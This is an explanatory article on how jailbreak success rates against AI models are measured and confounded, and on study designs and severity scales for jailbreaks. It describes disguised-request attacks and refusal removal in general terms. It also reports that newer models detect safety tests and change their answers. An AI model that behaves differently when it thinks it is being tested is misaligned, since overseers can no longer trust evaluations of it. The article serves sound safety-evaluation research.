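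Testing every model with the same basic prompt can underestimate what an attacker could get from a stronger model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the most basic prompt most often worked best for Haiku 4.5, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning most often did best when it worked in separate steps.

Refusals can also lower the capability score on the other axis of the graph. If a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions on a weapons-related test but refuses a quarter of those, it scores 60%, the same as a weaker model that knows 60% and answers them all. Models that refuse more therefore appear less capable, which makes it harder to detect a tendency for capable models to be more robust. This matters less for general exams, which contain few questions a model would refuse.

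*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic tested the dangerous capabilities of Claude 3 and 3.5 with "low-refusal" versions, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave results only for the model with its safety measures in place. Comparing those scores directly would make Gemini look less capable than it is.

Testers may also try harder on newer models, because those attract more attention and take more work to break. If they make three times as many tries on a new model, it can look easier to jailbreak than an old one even though each try is half as likely to work.

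Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news page, carried a report from The Decoder that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If a share $r$ of test requests look like a test to the model, then

$$\text{measured ASR} = r\,a_{\text{test}} + (1-r)\,a_{\text{real}},$$

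where $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{real}}$ are the success rates when the model does and doesn't recognise the test. Suppose these are 2% and 10% for both an old and a new model. If the old one recognises 10% of the requests as a test and the new one 70%, their measured rates are 9.2% and 4.4%. The new model appears twice as safe, but a real attacker would succeed equally often on both.

The error could also go the other way, because a model that realises nobody will misuse its answer might comply more readily in a test than in real use. It is unclear how much either effect has changed published jailbreak rates, but if more capable models are better at recognising tests, the rates could appear to change with capability when the underlying vulnerability does not.

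### Study designs that separate these effects

The most informative addition to a jailbreak study is a version of the same model without refusal training. It gives a ceiling on what a jailbreak could release, and testers can also put disguised requests to it. Let $B$ be the share of questions that this version answers correctly when asked plainly, and $D$ the share it answers correctly in disguise. If the released model answers a share $R$ correctly in the same disguise, then

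$$\frac{R}{B} = \frac{D}{B}\times\frac{R}{D}.$$

$D/B$ shows how much ability survives the disguise, and $R/D$ shows how much of that gets past the refusals. Here are two invented models that give away the same number of correct answers:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals, plain question ($B$) | 50% | 90% |
| No refusals, disguised question ($D$) | 10% | 72% |
| Released model, disguised question ($R$) | 9% | 9% |
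| Ability that survives the disguise ($D/B$) | 20% | 80% |
| Share that gets past refusals ($R/D$) | 90% | 12.5% |

The weak model rarely refuses but has trouble decoding the disguised request, while the strong model decodes it well but usually refuses. A simpler disguise that prevented refusals equally well would therefore help an attacker a lot on the weak model and little on the strong one. Separating refusals from decoding errors in this way assumes that removing the refusals leaves the model's other abilities unchanged.

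Outside researchers can often make a version of an open model that doesn't refuse requests, but they can't do this with a closed model. Nikolić and colleagues ask leading developers to give researchers access to such versions.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes a more aggressive approach, in which OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using tasks related to creating biological threats and hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on tests of dangerous capability. Because this training can add ability as well as remove refusals, the results estimate what someone who can retrain the model could achieve. The version that only lacks refusals gives a better upper limit for an attacker who can only write prompts.

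An easier control is to ask harmless questions in the same disguise. Nikolić and colleagues replaced the bombs in their reworded mathematics problems with things like unicorns, and kept only the problems the model could still solve. Strange wording alone was therefore unlikely to explain the errors under attack. This kind of control can't show whether a model answers harmful questions less accurately for another reason, such as complying but leaving out important details. Zhu and colleagues likewise assume that losses in accuracy on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful requests.

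Testers can control for unequal effort by giving every model the same attack budget. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same private tests on each new release and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the figures in November 2026 were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The attacks come from public competitions, so some may be older than the newest models, and little can be inferred from a single attempt about how often a persistent attacker would succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a larger search under identical conditions, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would do.

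Even with an equal budget, testers should be able to adapt their prompts to each model, as Zhu and colleagues did with their ten strategies. Otherwise, the test may favour whichever model happens to suit the chosen prompt.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak with a high ASR may release only information that any search engine could find, and can be much less dangerous than one that works on a single request. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a scale that accounts for this difference. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

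An earlier draft from Anthropic, limited to cybersecurity, shows how a scale of this kind can work. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily someone can discover it.

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of how often it works.

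In this scheme, accuracy affects the score for capability gain, which is lower if a jailbroken model produces many possible answers and the attacker needs expertise to find the good ones. The same jailbreak can therefore be more serious on a model with a low jailbreak tax, even if the attack success rate is identical.

Because the scores are added up, a jailbreak with the top score of 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four criteria, although the first may give attackers expert-level help. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this problem by letting reviewers raise the final level, but not lower it. The result then depends on their judgement, so the scale can't replace a measured success rate.

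Developers also can't grade jailbreaks they don't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find.

The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been a severe jailbreak before anyone else could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the same output today would be level 0. A jailbreak of the most capable model is therefore likely to be most serious soon after the model's release, before other models and tools can do the same things.
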